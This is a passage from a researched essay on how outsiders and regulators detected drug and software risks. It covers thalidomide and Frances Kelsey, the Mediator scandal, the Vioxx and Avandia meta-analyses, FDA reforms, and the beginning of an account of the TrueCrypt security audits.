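McBride's later career shows the risk of trusting an outsider because of one success. He later accused another morning-sickness drug, Debendox, of causing birth defects. In 1988 an inquiry found that he had falsified results from an experiment that tested a related drug on pregnant rabbits, and he lost his medical licence in 1993. Large studies found no increase in birth defects from Debendox, but its maker had already stopped selling it in 1983 because of the cost of lawsuits. US authorities approved the same combination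 of ingredients again in 2013.

### Frances Kelsey's refusal

From 1938, United States law required manufacturers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

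Kelsey thought there was too little evidence on how the body absorbed the drug and on its long-term effects, so she returned the application as incomplete. That restarted the 60 days. The company sent more material and pressed for approval, but Kelsey kept finding the material inadequate. In February 1961 she read Florence's letter about nerve damage and asked the company what it knew. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. During the war she had worked on quinine and found that rabbit embryos could not break it down as adult rabbits did, so she had reason to worry that a drug that damaged nerves might harm a foetus. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, after the news from Germany.

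Kelsey refused to let the company sell thalidomide until somebody showed that it was safe, and the delay lasted long enough for Lenz and McBride to discover that it caused birth defects. She also needed a letter from a doctor in Britain to know to ask about nerve damage. The doctor had no power to make the manufacturer answer, and Kelsey, who did, had no patients of her own in whom to see the damage.

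The FDA also had incomplete information about the drug's use. While the application was pending, Richardson-Merrell gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and the law did not require it to tell the FDA who received them. At least 17 affected children were born in the United States, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. In October 1962 Congress gave the FDA control over such trials and required companies to prove that a drug worked.

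An agency with the power to block dangerous drugs can also block useful ones, and the patients who would have benefited rarely find out. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving them. Economists still dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

### What Mediator was

By the 1990s France had the state monitoring that West Germany had lacked, with an agency that could suspend a drug, regional centres that collected reports of side effects, and expert commissions to assess them. Outsiders could criticise a medicine, but the state held nearly all the power and most of the data. Mediator, a drug that damaged heart valves, stayed on sale in France for 33 years.

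The French company Servier launched Mediator in 1976, officially for use alongside a diet by people with high blood fats and overweight diabetics. About 5 million people took it, according to the medical newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*. Many of them took it to lose weight. The body turns its active ingredient, benfluorex, into norfenfluramine, which suppresses appetite. Fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, which Servier sold openly as slimming drugs, also turn into norfenfluramine in the body. Norfenfluramine stimulates a receptor on the heart valves, which makes them thicken until they no longer close properly. It can also narrow the arteries of the lungs, causing pulmonary hypertension, a rare and often fatal rise in blood pressure there.

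The fullest account is by three government inspectors, Bensadon, Marie and Morelle (2011), in *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR®*. They reported that, at the recommended doses, all three drugs produced about the same blood concentration of norfenfluramine, roughly 50 nanograms per millilitre. The World Health Organization had also given benfluorex the ending "-orex", which marks appetite suppressants, and Servier had tried and failed to have it changed.

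### What the French agency knew

In 1995 an international study linked appetite suppressants to pulmonary hypertension, and France sharply restricted fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine. It suspended both in 1997. Pharmacists could still sell Mediator, a brand of benfluorex, because the medicines agency did not class it as an appetite suppressant. Yet in 1995 the health ministry had banned pharmacists from making up their own preparations of benfluorex, on the grounds that it was one.

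The inspectors reconstructed the warnings that followed:

| Date | Warning or response |
|---|---|
| May 1995 | Safety officials open an unofficial inquiry into benfluorex because it resembles fenfluramine |
| 1997–1998 | At least three warnings about misuse reach the agency, one from three senior doctors in the national health insurance system |
| September 1998 | European regulators begin discussing benfluorex at Italy's request |
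| February 1999 | The Marseille reporting centre records a patient with a damaged aortic valve |
| June 1999 | A doctor reports a case of pulmonary hypertension, and the agency's safety unit asks for a faster review |
| October 2003 | Spain's agency tells the European agency about a heart-valve case |
| November 2005 | The French safety commission asks for more studies |
| March 2007 | The commission asks for a full reassessment of risks and benefits |
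| September 2009 | The commission judges the risk unacceptable |
| November 2009 | France suspends Mediator |

The technical committee that screened such cases met 17 times between 1995 and 2005, but the drug never reached the national safety commission's formal agenda. The commission heard about it in July 1999 under "any other business". Its papers left out the valve case, although the safety unit had described that case in a note a month earlier. The unit then reclassified the case as doubtful without consulting the technical committee or asking Marseille for the full file. The inspectors found no reply to its request for a faster review.

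Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency should have withdrawn Mediator in 1999. That judgement relies partly on hindsight. Two patients are not many, and heart valves can leak for other reasons. At the trial, Servier's representative said the known cases had been too few to justify a proper study, though he conceded that the company had been wrong not to do one, *Le Quotidien du Médecin* reported. The inspectors' better argument was that patients had little to lose from the drug's withdrawal, because the agency's own reviewers had repeatedly found that it did little for diabetes. The agency also already knew the harm that Mediator's chemical relatives had done. It therefore needed less evidence than it would have wanted before withdrawing a life-saving drug.

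*Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* reports that sales of the drug ended in Italy in 2004 and in Spain in 2005, and that from 2006 it was still sold only in France, Portugal and Cyprus. Servier itself asked to end sales in Italy and Spain, which spared it a public ruling there. The French committees never received a clear account of the Spanish case.

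### Why the agency did not act

Servier hid information from the agency. The inspectors found that in 1999 it removed from a document for the agency a sentence acknowledging that benfluorex acted only through the substances the body made from it. But the agency had still seen enough to investigate hard. French officials had opened their inquiry in 1995 because of the chemical resemblance, the Italians had supplied detailed reports on norfenfluramine, and the agency's own staff had connected the chemistry with the two patients by June 1999. Mediator therefore does not support the view that disclosure matters more than who does the overseeing, because the state failed first in its internal reporting and then in acting.

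The inspectors thought that none of the agency's successive directors had received a proper account of the drug. In April 2006 the director signed a letter telling the national audit court that Mediator was no longer on sale, but it stayed on sale for another three years. Ministers apparently heard nothing about the danger until shortly before the drug was suspended.

When the commissions discussed Mediator, they usually asked for another study. In 2001 Servier sent a plan for a trial in which patients would have heart scans, but the inspectors found no sign that it took place. In 1997 the agency removed diabetes from the drug's approved uses, then reversed itself within two months. In 2007 it withdrew approval for treating blood fats but did not notify doctors, and the share of prescriptions outside the approved uses rose from about 20 per cent to about 70 per cent. The health insurance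 system kept paying most of the drug's cost even after an official committee judged its medical value insufficient in 1999.

Some of this looks like regulatory capture. Many of the agency's experts had ties to drug companies and did not always declare them. At least two of its senior officials formed financial links with Servier after leaving, and the industry's trade body had a representative on the commissions. The inspectors blamed a habit of working with companies until the two sides were producing decisions together, but did not allege bribery. They also described an overworked agency that made 80,000 decisions a year, feared lawsuits, and treated withdrawing a drug as an admission that it had been wrong to approve it. The inspectors had examined one drug in six weeks, in the middle of a scandal, and cautioned against generalising from that case.

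### Irène Frachon and *Prescrire*

The French medical journal *Prescrire*, which takes no advertising, had been writing about Mediator since 1986, according to its article *Mediator° disaster* (2024). The journal pointed out that the drug was related to fenfluramine and questioned its usefulness. Mediator stayed on the market for more than twenty years after this coverage began. *Prescrire* could assess the drug's chemistry as well as the agency could, but it had no patients of its own to study and no power over the drug.

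One reader of *Prescrire* was Irène Frachon, a lung specialist at the university hospital in Brest. She had trained at the Paris-area hospital whose doctors first warned about Servier's slimming drugs. In 2007 she treated a woman with pulmonary hypertension who was taking Mediator. She recognised the connection because of what she had read in *Prescrire*, and began searching the Brest hospital's records for patients with damaged heart valves.

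She and her colleagues then ran a case-control study, which compares the past exposure of people who have a disease with that of similar people who do not. The study, *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (2010), began with 682 patients whose mitral valve leaked. Nothing in the records explained the leak in 27 of them. The team matched each of these 27 to two patients of the same sex and similar age whose leak had a known cause. Without knowing which group each patient was in, the team then checked who had taken benfluorex. Nineteen of the 27 had taken it, compared with 3 of the 54 in the comparison group.

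The odds of exposure were 19 to 8 among the unexplained cases and 3 to 51 among the others, an odds ratio of about 40. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and past use of dexfenfluramine, the ratio fell to 17.1, with a confidence interval of 3.5 to 83. A study of one hospital could not establish how large the risk was, but even the low end of that range indicated a serious problem.

The agency had these results before it suspended Mediator. Frachon then wrote a book whose subtitle was a question about how many people had died. In 2010 Servier persuaded a court to order the subtitle removed, but an appeal court overturned the order in January 2011. A regulator could have warned the public without going through such a dispute.

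Bensadon and colleagues wrote that the alarm had come "from outside", and named *Prescrire* and Frachon first. Frachon, though, worked in a public hospital, as Lenz did. Both were outside the regulator, their salaries did not depend on it or on the manufacturer, and both saw patients directly.

### The insurer's records

The inspectors also counted Alain Weill among the outsiders, but he worked for the national health insurance fund, a public body. The fund held prescription records for nearly everyone in France and could link them to hospital stays. On 27 October 2009 it sent the agency a preliminary analysis that strongly suggested severe harm.

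Weill and colleagues published the full version in 2010. Their cohort study identified 1,048,173 people with diabetes, of whom 43,044 had taken benfluorex in 2006, and compared hospital admissions for leaking heart valves in 2007 and 2008 between those who had taken the drug and those who had not. After adjustment for age, sex and serious long-term illness, people who had taken benfluorex were 3.1 times as likely to be admitted, with a margin of error from 2.4 to 4.0. They were 3.9 times as likely to have a valve replaced.

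A *Letter to the Editor* criticised the study because the insurer's records did not include smoking or weight, and because people given Mediator on top of another diabetes drug may already have been sicker. These are fair objections to any study of this kind. A randomised trial avoids both problems because chance decides who gets which drug, and Servier had finally paid for one that included heart scans. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* (Derumeaux, Ernande and colleagues, 2012) compared Mediator with another diabetes drug, pioglitazone, and found the odds of valve leakage 2.97 times as high with Mediator. The similarity to Weill's figure is partly a coincidence, because a leak on a scan is much milder than one that puts someone in hospital. But the trial makes it very hard to blame the result on sicker patients. Bias against Servier is also an unlikely explanation,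 because the trial's lead author had represented the company before the agency's commissions in 2009.

An outsider therefore raised the alarm, and state data confirmed it. Frachon could not have studied a million people, and the insurer had not thought to look at Mediator until others gave it a reason. The safety commission had called the risk unacceptable a month before the insurer's analysis arrived, so the analysis mainly helped settle a question that others had raised. The insurer could not have done exactly this study much earlier, because it needed hospital records up to the end of 2008. But it could have started asking questions in 1998, when three of the system's own doctors were complaining about misuse.

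### How many people died

In a second report, in June 2011, the same inspectors put deaths at 500 to 2,000. Experts appointed by prosecutors estimated in 2013 that valve damage had caused 220 to 300 deaths in the short term and 1,300 to 1,800 in the longer term.

Estimates of Mediator's death toll vary widely because nobody could count the victims directly. A death certificate might record heart failure without mentioning a slimming pill taken years before. Researchers took the extra hospital admissions among diabetics who had used Mediator in 2006, estimated how many of those patients would die, and scaled the result up to everyone who had taken the drug since 1976. The epidemiologist Catherine Hill estimated about 500 deaths this way, and Agnès Fournier and Mahmoud Zureik estimated about 1,300. The result depends heavily on how long researchers assume patients remain in danger after going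 into hospital. People without diabetes who took the drug to lose weight may also have faced a different level of risk than the diabetics in the insurer's study, and estimates based on valve disease leave out deaths from pulmonary hypertension.

Compensation claims also indicate the scale, though most concern people who survived their injuries. By the end of June 2026, experts at the state compensation office had examined 9,800 claims and attributed 3,997 of them to the drug, according to Servier's *État des demandes de patients traitées dans le cadre de la procédure* (2026).

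### The courts

In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and of involuntary manslaughter and injury, acquitted it of fraud, and fined it €2.7 million. The court also fined the medicines agency €303,000 for having "seriously failed in its health policing mission", as quoted in pharmaphorum's *Servier facing €431m penalties in new Mediator judgment*. The agency did not appeal.

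Servier and the prosecutors appealed, and in December 2023 the appeal court went further than the trial court. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023), Servier had knowingly concealed the drug's effect on appetite, and had obtained its original authorisation and every renewal up to 2007 by fraud. The judges thought the company should have warned the agency, doctors and patients about pulmonary hypertension from 1995, and about heart valves from 1997 at the latest. They raised the fines to about €9.2 million and ordered six Servier companies to pay health insurers €415.6 million for their financial losses. Jean-Philippe Seta, Servier's former second in command, received a four-year sentence, with three years suspended and the rest to be served at home with an electronic tag. *Le Quotidien du Médecin* reported that Seta had admitted a "severe" error in judging the risk but denied wanting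 to hide it. Servier announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court.

In 2016 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, held the state liable for failing to suspend or withdraw Mediator, despite the company's deception. The liability ran from 7 July 1999, the day the safety commission had discussed the drug under "any other business".

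## Vioxx and Avandia: outside analysts judging approved drugs

Irène Frachon could link Mediator to heart-valve damage by looking at individual patients, because nothing else explained the damage. Heart attacks are much harder to trace to a drug because they have many other causes. If a drug raises the risk by a third or a half, researchers can detect the increase only by comparing thousands of people who took it with thousands who did not.

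Drug companies' own trials contain many such comparisons. Outsiders can pool the results of several trials, a technique called meta-analysis, without treating any patients. In the 2000s, researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital in Ohio, used trial results to challenge two drugs that the FDA had approved in May 1999. Later evidence confirmed their warning about the painkiller Vioxx, but researchers still dispute their warning about the diabetes drug Avandia.

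### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen. *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (Kweder, 2004), the FDA's testimony to a Senate hearing, reports that the trials before approval included about 5,000 patients taking the drug and showed no excess of heart attacks or strokes.

Merck then ran a larger trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or a high dose of Vioxx. Vioxx halved the rate of serious damage to the stomach and gut, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But 20 people in the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group.

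VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients in that much pain would have dropped out. The gap could therefore mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

Merck's article on VIGOR, published in November 2000, counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks, because the other three happened after a cut-off date. The FDA posted the full count online for a public meeting of its advisers in February 2001. In *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (2001), the Cleveland cardiologists Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol used FDA documents to calculate that the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clot-related events in VIGOR was 2.38 times as high with Vioxx as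 with naproxen (95 per cent confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00). To work out which drug was responsible for the difference, they compared the yearly rate of heart attacks on Vioxx, 0.74 per cent, with the rate among people who had taken a placebo in earlier aspirin trials, 0.52 per cent. This was weak evidence, because rheumatoid arthritis also raises the risk of heart attack. The three cardiologists called for further trials rather than a ban.

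The FDA generally had no power to order a trial of a drug already on sale, and Merck never completed one designed to answer the question. The answer came from APPROVe, which tested whether Vioxx stopped colon polyps from growing back. It compared the ordinary dose with a placebo in 2,586 patients. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). Naproxen could not explain that result, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

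### When the evidence was sufficient

A cumulative meta-analysis pools trial results again each time another trial ends, to find out when the combined result first became hard to explain by chance. Peter Jüni and colleagues did this with 18 trials in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004). By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk with Vioxx was 2.30 times as high as without it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The result was similar whether the comparison group took a placebo, naproxen or a different painkiller. They also pooled 11 observational studies, which suggested that naproxen prevented only about 14 per cent of heart attacks. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

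Jüni and colleagues included only trials in patients with joint and muscle disorders. They therefore left out Merck's placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's disease, one of which had shown no excess risk after 14 months, according to Kweder. In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues published an analysis that included the Alzheimer's trials, using patient records from Merck that they had obtained as consultants to people suing the company. In 30 placebo-controlled trials, the relative risk was 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) by June 2001 and 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) by April 2002. These estimates were lower than Jüni's, and the risk became apparent somewhat later than in Jüni's analysis, but still more than two years before the withdrawal.

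### The office that approved the drug

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, reached a similar conclusion from inside the government. He and colleagues studied the records of 1.39 million patients at Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with users of Celebrex, a rival painkiller, people on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and people on lower doses had 1.5 times the risk.

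In 2004, David Graham told senators that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions before a conference that August (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, Graham 2004). The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing them because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against high doses. Eight days before Merck withdrew Vioxx, a manager in Graham's office called the study "a scientific rumor".

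Graham blamed the way the FDA divided the work. The Office of New Drugs both approved medicines and decided what to do if they later seemed dangerous, while the Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade it. Graham argued that reviewers who had declared a drug safe would resist evidence that they had been wrong. This problem differs somewhat from capture, because reviewers can resist such evidence without any loyalty to the company. But Graham also accused the agency of treating industry as its client.

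Graham also objected to the standard of proof. The FDA usually wants 95 per cent certainty that a drug works before approving it, which protects patients from useless drugs. He said it then wanted 95 per cent certainty that an approved drug was harmful before acting, which leaves patients exposed while the evidence builds up.

Kweder, the deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, replied at the same hearing that FDA scientists had raised fair questions about Graham's statistics and that he had revised his conclusions voluntarily. The label already advised against long-term use of the high dose. She also argued that placebo-controlled trials could separate the drug's effects from those of smoking or high blood pressure better than a health plan's records could. She credited the withdrawal to the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials", but elsewhere in her statement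 she said Merck had begun the trials to find new uses for Vioxx. The FDA had insisted on careful monitoring of patients' hearts.

The acting head of the FDA's drug centre called Graham's research "junk science", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, but *The Lancet* published it in early 2005. Graham's estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States was much less certain. He applied the risks from two Merck trials to everyone who had taken the drug. His Kaiser study implied about 28,000.

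The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review its safety system. In 2006 the institute's committee recommended that the agency's drug-approval and safety offices share authority over drugs already on sale.

### Pooling 42 trials of Avandia

The FDA approved Avandia (rosiglitazone) because it lowered blood sugar. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), had not shown that the drug prevented heart attacks, which kill many people with diabetes. By 2006 Avandia was earning about $3.3 billion a year.

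For *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) screened 116 trials and kept the 48 that randomly assigned patients to Avandia or something else, treated every group for a similar time and lasted more than 24 weeks. They then left out six trials because nobody in them had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The other 42 recorded 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on Avandia and 72 among 12,283 patients on other treatments.

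Dividing heart attacks by patients across all the trials gives rates of 0.55 per cent with Avandia and 0.59 per cent without it, which makes the drug look slightly protective. This is misleading because the trials were so different. One of them, ADOPT, followed patients for about four years and gave Avandia to only a third of them. It therefore accounted for 41 of the 72 heart attacks in the comparison groups, though its patients on Avandia had heart attacks at a higher rate than its other patients.

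A meta-analysis avoids this trap by comparing patients only with others in the same trial. Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which suits rare events. For each trial, it calculates how many heart attacks the Avandia group would have had if the drug made no difference. Suppose 200 patients take Avandia, 100 take something else, and three people have heart attacks. The expected number in the Avandia group is two, so if all three were in that group, the excess is one. The method then combines the trials:

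ln(odds ratio) = Σ(O − E) ÷ ΣV

*O* is the observed number of heart attacks in a trial's Avandia group, *E* is the expected number, and *V* measures how much *O* would vary by chance.

The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98). For cardiovascular deaths, of which there were 39 with Avandia and 22 without, it was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74). An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect, so only the heart attack result was statistically significant, and it barely was. The formula and the published interval imply that the Avandia groups had only about 13 more heart attacks than expected. Reclassifying two or three of them could have made the result non-significant. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that small changes in classification could affect the ratios.

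### Trials with no events

In a trial without heart attacks, *O*, *E* and *V* are all zero, so including it would not change the Peto result. Critics thought that leaving out these trials lost useful evidence that heart attacks were rare in both groups. Later in 2007, George Diamond, Leon Bax and Sanjay Kaul reanalysed the data using a continuity correction, which adds a fraction of an event to each group so that every trial counts. A trial with two equal groups and no events then counts as evidence of no difference and pulls the overall ratio towards 1. Their ratios were smaller and no longer statistically significant. But the correction adds events that never happened, and the result depends on how many it adds.

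In *Rosiglitazone*, Singh and Loke pointed out in reply to Friedrich that other researchers had tried several pooling methods and still found a similar increase in risk. The choice of method therefore probably mattered less than the quality of the data. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes 54 Avandia trials presented to the FDA in 2010. In two-thirds of them, a larger share of patients dropped out of the comparison group than out of the Avandia group. If a trial stops recording heart attacks when patients leave, a group that loses more people will seem healthier than it is. Analysts can correct for this only if they know when each patient left and when each heart attack happened.

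### The company's trial register

Nissen and Wolski found 35 of their 42 trials on a GSK website, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. Nissen called the website "a treasure trove" in an interview quoted by KevinMD (2007). GSK set it up after Eliot Spitzer, New York State's attorney general, sued the company in June 2004 for allegedly hiding unfavourable trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children. To settle the suit, GSK agreed that August to pay $2.5 million and to post summaries of its trials online. It began with 65 trials of Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*.

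The analysis therefore depended on a state lawyer's power to sue over a different drug. Most of the remaining trials came from documents on the FDA's website. Nissen and Wolski needed no permission to use either source, but they could not have made GSK publish anything.

### What the FDA already had

The FDA had better data than Nissen and Wolski, and had it earlier. In August 2006 GSK sent the agency its own pooled analysis of 42 trials, most of which were also in Nissen and Wolski's analysis. It showed 31 per cent more heart attacks and related problems with Avandia (95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio, 1.01 to 1.70). GSK also sent a study of insurance records for 33,363 patients, which showed no increase.

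The FDA did not tell the public about either study. Its commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, explained to a House committee in June 2007 that the studies conflicted and that a premature warning might lead patients to stop treating their diabetes. FDA scientists had also noticed that GSK had mixed together patients from different trials, the mistake that the Peto method avoids. They started their own analysis but still had not finished it nine months later, when Nissen and Wolski published theirs. The FDA issued a safety alert the same day.

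GSK had seen the article early because one of the journal's reviewers broke the rules and faxed it to the company. GSK's head of research then wrote in an e-mail that the FDA, Nissen and GSK "all come to comparable conclusions" (quoted in Nissen, 2010, *Setting the RECORD Straight*). The public learned of the e-mail only because the Senate Finance Committee investigated. Secrecy kept outsiders from finding the risk sooner, but it does not explain the FDA's silence.

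### Restriction and reversal

In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that Avandia increased the risk of heart problems, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, but 22 to 1 against taking it off the market. That November the FDA added a warning that described the evidence on heart attacks as inconclusive.

Both sides were waiting for RECORD, a trial GSK had promised European regulators. It followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years. The FDA (2010) reported a ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) for its main outcome, which combined cardiovascular deaths with hospital admissions. For heart attacks alone the ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), a range compatible both with no effect and with Nissen and Wolski's estimate.

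Nissen thought the RECORD trial was unreliable. Patients and their doctors knew who was taking Avandia, and 40 per cent of those assigned to it had stopped by the end, which would hide any harm. The trial also recorded so few heart attacks that Nissen suspected it had missed most of them. He could not check, because GSK held the patient files. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, could read them, and in 2010 he reported errors and missing cases that favoured Avandia.

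The FDA's approving and safety offices gave opposite advice that year. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, "split the difference", in the words of Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010). In September she kept Avandia on sale but restricted it to some existing users and to patients for whom other drugs did not work or were unsuitable. Europe suspended the drug on the same day. The safety office now had real influence on the FDA's decision, though it still could not act alone.

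NEJM's *FDA and EMA Split on Fate of Avandia* (2010) reported that the FDA also halted TIDE, a trial that would have compared Avandia directly with pioglitazone, a similar drug. Giving volunteers a drug that the agency considered too risky for most patients would have been hard to justify. But TIDE was also the trial most likely to show whether the warning about Avandia was right, so restricting the drug in response to the warning made the warning harder to check.

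The FDA instead ordered GSK to commission an independent re-examination of RECORD. Specialists at Duke University reviewed the patients' records and in 2013 largely confirmed the original result. Three senior FDA officials wrote that they did "not find a cardiovascular signal of concern", according to Medical Xpress (2013). The review could correct how heart attacks had been classified, but not the effect of so many patients stopping the drug.

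The FDA removed the main restrictions that November, but conceded in *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013) that "some scientific uncertainty" remained. It ended the rest of the programme in 2015. *FDA Moves to Loosen Restrictions on Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2013), published by Worst Pills, Best Pills, objected that no new evidence had reduced the concern. Fernando Ovalle, a diabetes specialist, told AJMC that the drug "never was a problem".

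### What patient-level data added

GSK later let outside researchers study anonymous records of individual patients. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, used these records to reanalyse 33 trials with 21,156 patients, then added 103 trials for which they had only summaries.

| Evidence on Avandia | Ratio for heart attacks | 95% interval |
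|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, summaries of 42 trials | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| RECORD | 1.14 | 0.80 to 1.63 |
| Wallach and colleagues, patient records | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
| Wallach and colleagues, patient records and summaries | 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.35 |

With the Peto method, the patient records gave 1.30 (1.02 to 1.67), so whether the result was significant still depended on the choice of method. Including trials with no events made almost no difference. The records also showed more heart attacks than GSK's summaries in 26 of the 29 trials the team could compare, and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. Nissen and Wolski could not have known this, nor could they tell whether the same patient had both a heart attack and a cardiovascular death, or how long each patient had taken the drug before falling ill.

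Nobody seriously disputes that Avandia causes heart failure; the ratio in the patient records was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09), and the FDA had warned about the risk since 2001. The dispute is about whether it also causes heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski's estimate of a 43 per cent increase is probably too high, but the later studies do not rule out a smaller one, so calling their warning a false alarm would be premature.

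Even with access to patient records, outside researchers were at a disadvantage to the FDA. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross could use the data only on a secure server and for a fixed period, as they describe in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data* (2021). After they published their analysis, Marciniak questioned some of their numbers. They found that they had undercounted deaths in four trials, in one case probably because GSK had not supplied a complete file. Their access had expired by then, so they could not rerun the analysis, but they remained confident in its main conclusions.

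### New powers and Sentinel

In September 2007, four months after Nissen and Wolski's article, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale, order label changes and restrict who could receive a risky drug. Before then, the FDA often had to negotiate. Almost two years passed between Merck's submission of the VIGOR results and the new Vioxx label. The FDA used the new powers to require TIDE and to impose the 2010 restrictions on Avandia.

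The same law required companies to post the results of many more trials on a public register, a national version of what New York had obtained from GSK. But Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that sponsors had posted only 41 per cent of the required results on time.

Congress also told the FDA to build a system, which became Sentinel, for analysing the health records of 100 million people. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records but store them in a common format. The FDA sends them a program to run and gets back totals rather than patients' names. It can therefore look for an increase in a common illness without waiting for doctors to report suspected side effects.

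Such a system might have detected the danger of Vioxx before 2004, but not immediately. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* tested the idea on British patient records and found a statistically significant increase in cardiovascular events only after the drug had been on sale for three years. According to Jüni, the trials had provided enough evidence sooner.

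The FDA can also use Sentinel to check alarms. After dabigatran, a blood thinner, went on sale in 2010, doctors sent the agency many reports of serious bleeding. In records from Sentinel's pilot, new users of dabigatran bled less often than people starting warfarin, an older drug, which suggested that doctors were more likely to report bleeding when the drug was new. But the comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of 134,000 older patients did, and found that bleeding in the brain was less common with dabigatran than with warfarin, but serious bleeding in the gut was 28 per cent more common. Its lead author was David Graham, who still worked at the agency.

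The dispute over Avandia also led the FDA, from 2008, to expect makers of new diabetes drugs to run trials large enough to rule out a substantial increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. One such trial, of saxagliptin, found no increase in these but 27 per cent more hospital admissions for heart failure. Researchers then looked for the same effect in Sentinel's records and did not find it. The FDA relied on the trial and added a warning about heart failure in 2016.

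## TrueCrypt and xz: security audits of open-source software

The outsiders who questioned Vioxx and Avandia had less data than the FDA. Open-source software removes most of that disadvantage because developers publish the source code, the instructions they write to create a program. The licence normally lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Companies, governments and volunteers build on the same open-source components, so a single flaw can expose millions of computers.

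Anyone may read open-source code, but few people have the skill and time to find flaws in it. In a security audit, specialists read the code and try to break the program, usually for a fixed fee and within an agreed scope. If they announced a flaw immediately, attackers could exploit it before users had a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to repair the flaw (often 90 days), and then publishes it.

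A state agency and a group of outsiders each audited TrueCrypt, a free program that encrypts files and whole disks. Both could read all of its code, so what the developers chose to disclose cannot explain any differences between their results.

### The German state's analysis

TrueCrypt first appeared in 2004. Its developers never gave their names, and the Free Software Foundation did not accept it as free software because of its unusual licence. The journalist Hanno Böck reported in a conference talk, *The secret TrueCrypt security audit*, that two companies, Sirrix and Escrypt, audited the program in 2010 for BSI, Germany's federal office for information security.

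The companies divided the work into seven packages. The third, *Untersuchung TrueCrypt Arbeitspaket 3 Angriffsszenarien und Bedrohungsanalyse* (2010), is a threat analysis dated 16 November. It starts from what an attacker might want, such as the encrypted data or the password, and works backwards through the ways of getting it. It covers attackers ranging from a curious colleague to an intelligence service. Many of the precautions it lists have nothing to do with encryption, such as locking the settings that decide which disk a computer starts from and gluing the memory modules in place.

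In the fifth package, *Untersuchung TrueCrypt Arbeitspaket 5 Prüfungen* (2010), the auditors compared the code for AES, TrueCrypt's main cipher, line by line with the official standard. They also disassembled the compiled machine code, in case a fault lay there. They judged the code trustworthy and found no back door (a secret way around the encryption).

The auditors did find places where TrueCrypt left pieces of a key or password in the computer's memory after using them. On Windows, for instance, when the password cache was full, the program dropped an old password without erasing it, so someone with access to the memory could recover it. The auditors estimated that fixing the Linux code would take five person-days, allowing at least one full day for each fix. They also warned that most of the AES code was open to timing attacks, in which an attacker works out a key from tiny differences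 in how long encryption takes, but they did not assess whether such an attack was practical.

### How the analysis became public

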